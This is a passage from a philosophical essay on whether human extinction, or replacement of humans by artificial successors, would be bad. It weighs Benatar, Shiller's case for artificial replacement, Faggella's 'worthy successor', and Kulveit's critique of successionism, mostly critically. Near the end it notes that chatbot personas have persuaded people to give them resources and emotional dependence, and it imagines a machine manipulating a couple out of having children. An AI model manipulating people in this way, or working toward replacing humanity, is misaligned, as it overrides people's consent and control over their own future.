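2. Anyone who stays alive will suffer at least a little.
3. So a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly ought to use it.

Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought the example refuted the theory. Popper could answer that his principle was only one of several for governments, and that another might forbid killing. This answer seems right, but it gives up the first premise. A negative utilitarian who keeps the premise can say that any real attempt would cause panic and leave maimed survivors, but that reply would fail if someone built a weapon that killed everyone at once and without warning.

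Ordinary utilitarianism is more open to a similar objection than Smart's paper suggests. The philosopher Simon Knutsson points out that if a ruler could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, a theory that counts only total happiness and suffering would require him to do it. The problem in both cases is that the people killed have no right to refuse, so the world-exploder's argument would be the same even if all of them objected.

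David Benatar's argument is meant seriously, and it works quite differently. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar, a South African philosopher, claims that coming into existence always harms the person who does. He compares someone's existing with her never existing:

| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Good |
| Pleasure | Good | Not bad |

Benatar's argument depends on how he values never existing. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. On this view, a person who comes into existence gets pain she could have avoided and pleasure she would never have missed, so even a delightful life with a single pinprick in it is worse than never existing. He supports this asymmetry with judgments that many people share. We think it wrong to have a child who would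 live in agony, but we don't think a couple wrongs a happy child by not having her. And we are sorry for people who suffer on a distant island, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty one.

Critics object that Benatar applies two standards. If the absence of pain can be good even though it is good for nobody, the absence of pleasure should count as bad even though it is bad for nobody. If an absence has to matter to someone, then absent pain is merely "not bad", and a happy life can be better than never existing. Benatar replies that only his version explains the judgments about children and islands. But Johann Frick offers another explanation, which compares having children to making promises, which we needn't make but must keep if we do. We have reason to ensure that any child we create has a life worth living, but no duty to create one. This accounts for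 the judgments about the couple and the child in agony, without implying that a pinprick of pain is enough to make a life not worth starting.

Benatar also argues that our lives are worse than we think, because people forget pain and adapt to misfortune. Perhaps they do, but it is still hard to believe that an eighty-year-old widow who says she is glad to have lived is mistaken.

Benatar says neither of his arguments permits killing. He distinguishes a life worth *starting* from a life worth *continuing*, and thinks that people who already exist usually have a strong interest in continuing to live. He counts death among the harms that make him sorry we were born. He therefore hopes humanity will end because people stop having children, but he defends a legal right to have them, though he wishes nobody would use it. The newcomers who put a contraceptive in the water would need to add a premise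 about force before they could cite him.

The newcomers also couldn't cite Benatar as a reason for humans to make way for them. They feel pain too, so on his argument their children would be harmed by existing as much as ours would. The same is true of any machine that can suffer. If the argument were sound, neither group should have children, and the valley would eventually be empty.

### Would an early end be worse than a late one?

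One can accept that life is good and still doubt that human extinction is a calamity. The British philosopher James Lenman put the doubt in a 2002 article, *On Becoming Extinct*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity will end at some time, and whatever is bad about being the last generation will then happen to somebody.
2. Seen from no particular time, it doesn't matter how many humans there are altogether.
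3. So, seen from no particular time, it doesn't matter whether the end comes sooner or later.

Lenman also denies that history has a natural shape, like a novel's, that an early end would spoil. But he thinks people alive now have their own reasons to want humanity to go on, which come from their children, plans and attachments. He calls these reasons generation-centred. They resemble Williams's appeal to what is "more important to us", except that "us" means a generation rather than a species.

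Someone who thinks that more happy lives make the world better will reject the second premise. Frick accepts something close to that premise but still resists the conclusion. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something valuable in this way is to preserve it rather than produce as much of it as possible. Similarly, a museum with one Vermeer should protect it even though the paint will crumble one day, but has no duty to wish that Vermeer had painted more. Frick's view is close to Cohen's bias towards existing value, applied to the species.

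This answers Lenman well because it explains how the date of the end can matter although the number of people doesn't. It is less clear how much the date matters. A curator who could save the Vermeer only by locking a visitor in the burning room would have to let the painting burn. Likewise, Frick's reason can support great effort and expense on humanity's behalf without supporting the fire in the valley.

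In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler considers how humanity's end would affect the last people. He asks the reader to suppose that she will live a full life but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. In a second version, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler conjectures that many people would lose heart in both cases. A scientist who expects a cure for cancer to take fifty years would have little reason to start work on it. He suspects that the damage would spread to art and scholarship, and perhaps to ordinary pleasures. If so, we depend on people who don't yet exist, and in some ways their existence matters more to us than our own survival does.

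Nobody has run this experiment, and Susan Wolf, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, was less gloomy. She thought people might go on making music and looking after one another, and might value these things more. We already know that humanity will end eventually, and few of us lose our motivation because of it. Scheffler can reply that a billion years is too far off to affect what we do, but then the effect he attributes to extinction depends partly on how soon it comes.

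If Scheffler's conjecture is right, even in a milder form, the childless ending could harm the last people a good deal, including those who chose it. In the earlier cases, it seemed to harm nobody as long as people chose it freely. The possible harm gives each of the last people a reason to reconsider, and a much stronger complaint against anyone who imposed the ending on them. But it does not always give them a reason to want *human* successors. Although the cancer researcher needs human patients, a mathematician might be content if the newcomers finished her proof.

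### Making way for something better

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) is the clearest academic argument for letting others finish everything:

1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. We may soon be able to design artificial creatures with whatever traits we like, and so with much better lives than ours.
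3. Humans would use resources that such creatures could put to better use.
4. So we should arrange for our own extinction and leave the planet to them.

The first premise is attractive as long as "future generations" means our descendants, but Shiller needs it to cover whoever comes next. Someone who wants to preserve humanity, as Frick does, can reply that replacing a thing does not improve it. And if Scheffler is even partly right, the harm to the last humans is not small.

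The third premise is weaker still. Suppose that a given amount of land and energy produces ten times as much well-being in artificial lives as in human ones, and that humans keep 1% of it. If a world with only humans in it scores 1, the shared world scores

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 1 = 9.91,$$

and a world without humans scores 10. (The numbers are invented.) Nearly all of the gain comes from creating the new creatures. Getting rid of humanity adds less than 1% to it. A strict maximiser would want that last hundredth, but anybody who gives a little weight to humanity's continuing, or to people's wish for children of their own, would leave it alone.

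Some utilitarians make the more modest claim that an impartial person has no built-in preference for a human future over an AI one. They agree that it would be terrible for the people alive at the time if AIs killed them. But they argue that an asteroid that killed everyone might end all civilisation on Earth for good, whereas AIs that outlived us could go on building one. Someone who cares about well-being, whoever has it, therefore can't treat the two losses as alike without evidence that the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours. These utilitarians suspect that people who claim impartial grounds for preferring a human future are quietly favouring their own species.

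They are right about the built-in preference. But it doesn't follow that we should be neutral when we know nothing about the successors, because we do know something about ourselves. Humans are conscious, and many have lives they are glad of. For machines, both points are open. Let *p* be the chance that the successors would be conscious and live well, and *v* the value of their future in that case, with a human future counting as 1. Let *q* be the chance that they would be conscious and miserable, and *s* how bad that would be. If a future without consciousness is worth nothing, replacement improves the expected total only when

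$$pv - qs > 1.$$

If the successors' lives would be merely as good as ours, *v* is 1, and any doubt about their consciousness counts against the exchange. Even if *v* and *s* are both 10, a 30% chance of flourishing and a 20% chance of misery give 3 − 2 = 1, which is no gain. A utilitarian could raise *v* by supposing that machines would settle far more of the galaxy than humans could, but that would raise *s* too. Whatever the numbers, she also has a reason to wait, because humans who stay may learn whether the machines are conscious and can change course. If humans go first and the machines aren't conscious, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

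Daniel Faggella, an American writer and entrepreneur, accepts a condition of this kind. By a "worthy successor" he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He thinks it must be conscious and must keep extending its powers, and he has warned against a careless race that might produce an unworthy one. But he is impatient with people who want humans to stay in charge. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes him as saying that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth, and as hoping for something "above man as man is above rodents".

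The comparison with rodents is not reassuring, since mice would be foolish to welcome us. Greater value also doesn't obviously bring a right to rule. A brilliant surgeon may be worth more to the world than her neighbour without being entitled to his house. The test in Faggella's definition is whether *you* would gladly hand over the future. He could take this test further, because your willingness gives only your own consent, not that of someone who would refuse.

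### Humanity's defenders

Lavazza and Vilaça reply to arguments for extinction by claiming that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value". They rely on Guy Kahane's suggestion that a thing's importance depends on its share of the value around it. If there is no life elsewhere, all the value in the universe may be on Earth, and humans account for most of it because they can do and feel more than other animals. Our disappearance would then be a loss on a cosmic scale.

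Williams would have found the last step comic, but even people who don't share his view can see a difficulty. Kahane's reasoning makes our importance depend on our being alone, so we matter less once the newcomers have landed, and we may not matter much if they are better at everything that made us valuable. Lavazza and Vilaça base humanity's worth on sentience, consciousness and reason. This gives them an answer to Benatar but hardly any to Shiller, because a successor could have more of all three. They also don't require humanity's artificial heirs to be conscious, as long as they are rational. This is a serious concession, because a rational heir that felt nothing might preserve our books forever without enjoying any of them.

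Their view of who should decide is odder. They note that an emergency may leave no time for democratic procedures, and they suggest that an algorithm might choose which human characteristics to pass on. But even people willing to have heirs might want a say in what those heirs are like.

Kulveit instead asks why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it might destroy us, and nobody likes to think of themselves as the villain. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad. Ideas that relieve this discomfort tend to catch on, and successionism relieves it by letting builders see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and by promising that the future will be good. Kulveit shows how many of its ingredients already existed, from disgust at human cruelty to the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our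 "mind children".

This is a plausible account of some people's enthusiasm, so anyone who feels the attraction should look at the arguments again. Kulveit acknowledges that the account doesn't refute any of them. The origin of morality didn't refute the rule against massacres either. One reader complained that it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write almost the same essay about the fear of AI.

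Kulveit adds some direct replies in an appendix, and they vary in quality. He says that going extinct would betray the generations who struggled to get us here. But a farmer's son may sell the farm, however hard his grandparents worked on it. Kulveit also says that people alive now have no right to decide for all the humans who might exist later. But if those humans never exist, it is hard to say whom the decision wrongs, and choosing to carry on decides for them too. He is more convincing when he points out that humans could still become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that a handover chosen by those wiser people would be very different from one brought about by competition between companies. His best and simplest point is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so any replacement of humanity would probably happen through force or trickery.

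The philosopher Émile Torres, a persistent critic of enthusiasm for human extinction in Silicon Valley, comes close to treating that point as the only one that matters. *Human Extinction* (2023) describes what Torres calls equivalence views, which hold that the badness of extinction depends entirely on how it comes about. Someone who holds such a view can condemn killing or coercing humans to make room for machines without having to show that a world of machines would be worse. But they must also accept that extinction would not be bad if everybody freely chose it and it hurt nobody. Frick would object that this leaves out the value humanity has in itself, which the Vermeer example illustrates.

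### How far consent could go

A voluntary end to humanity would be harder to bring about than its supporters may realise. Suppose that Shiller convinces 99% of the eight billion people alive, and they have no children. The other 1%, about 80 million people, remain unconvinced. If each couple among them raises three children, and their descendants do the same, the population will return to eight billion after about twelve generations, or three to four hundred years. Humanity would end by consent only if practically everyone agreed, including every later generation born to the doubters.

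So if replacement depends on each person's consent, humans will probably end up sharing the world with their successors. For there to be no humans left, somebody would have to stop the 80 million from having children, or take what they need to live. Shiller's premises give each person a reason to make a sacrifice, but they don't justify forcing anyone to make it, just as a good argument for charity doesn't justify taking people's money. Only the world-exploder's kind of reasoning, in which nobody has a right to refuse, would justify forcing people to give up survival.

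The successors might instead persuade the 80 million. Whether that counted as consent would depend on how they did it. Kulveit mentions that some chatbot personas have already persuaded people to give them resources and depend on them emotionally, though the personas have made no evident progress in moral philosophy. If a much cleverer machine told a young couple that the kindest thing they could do was to have no children, the couple would need a way to tell whether it had given them a good reason or had just said whatever would persuade them.
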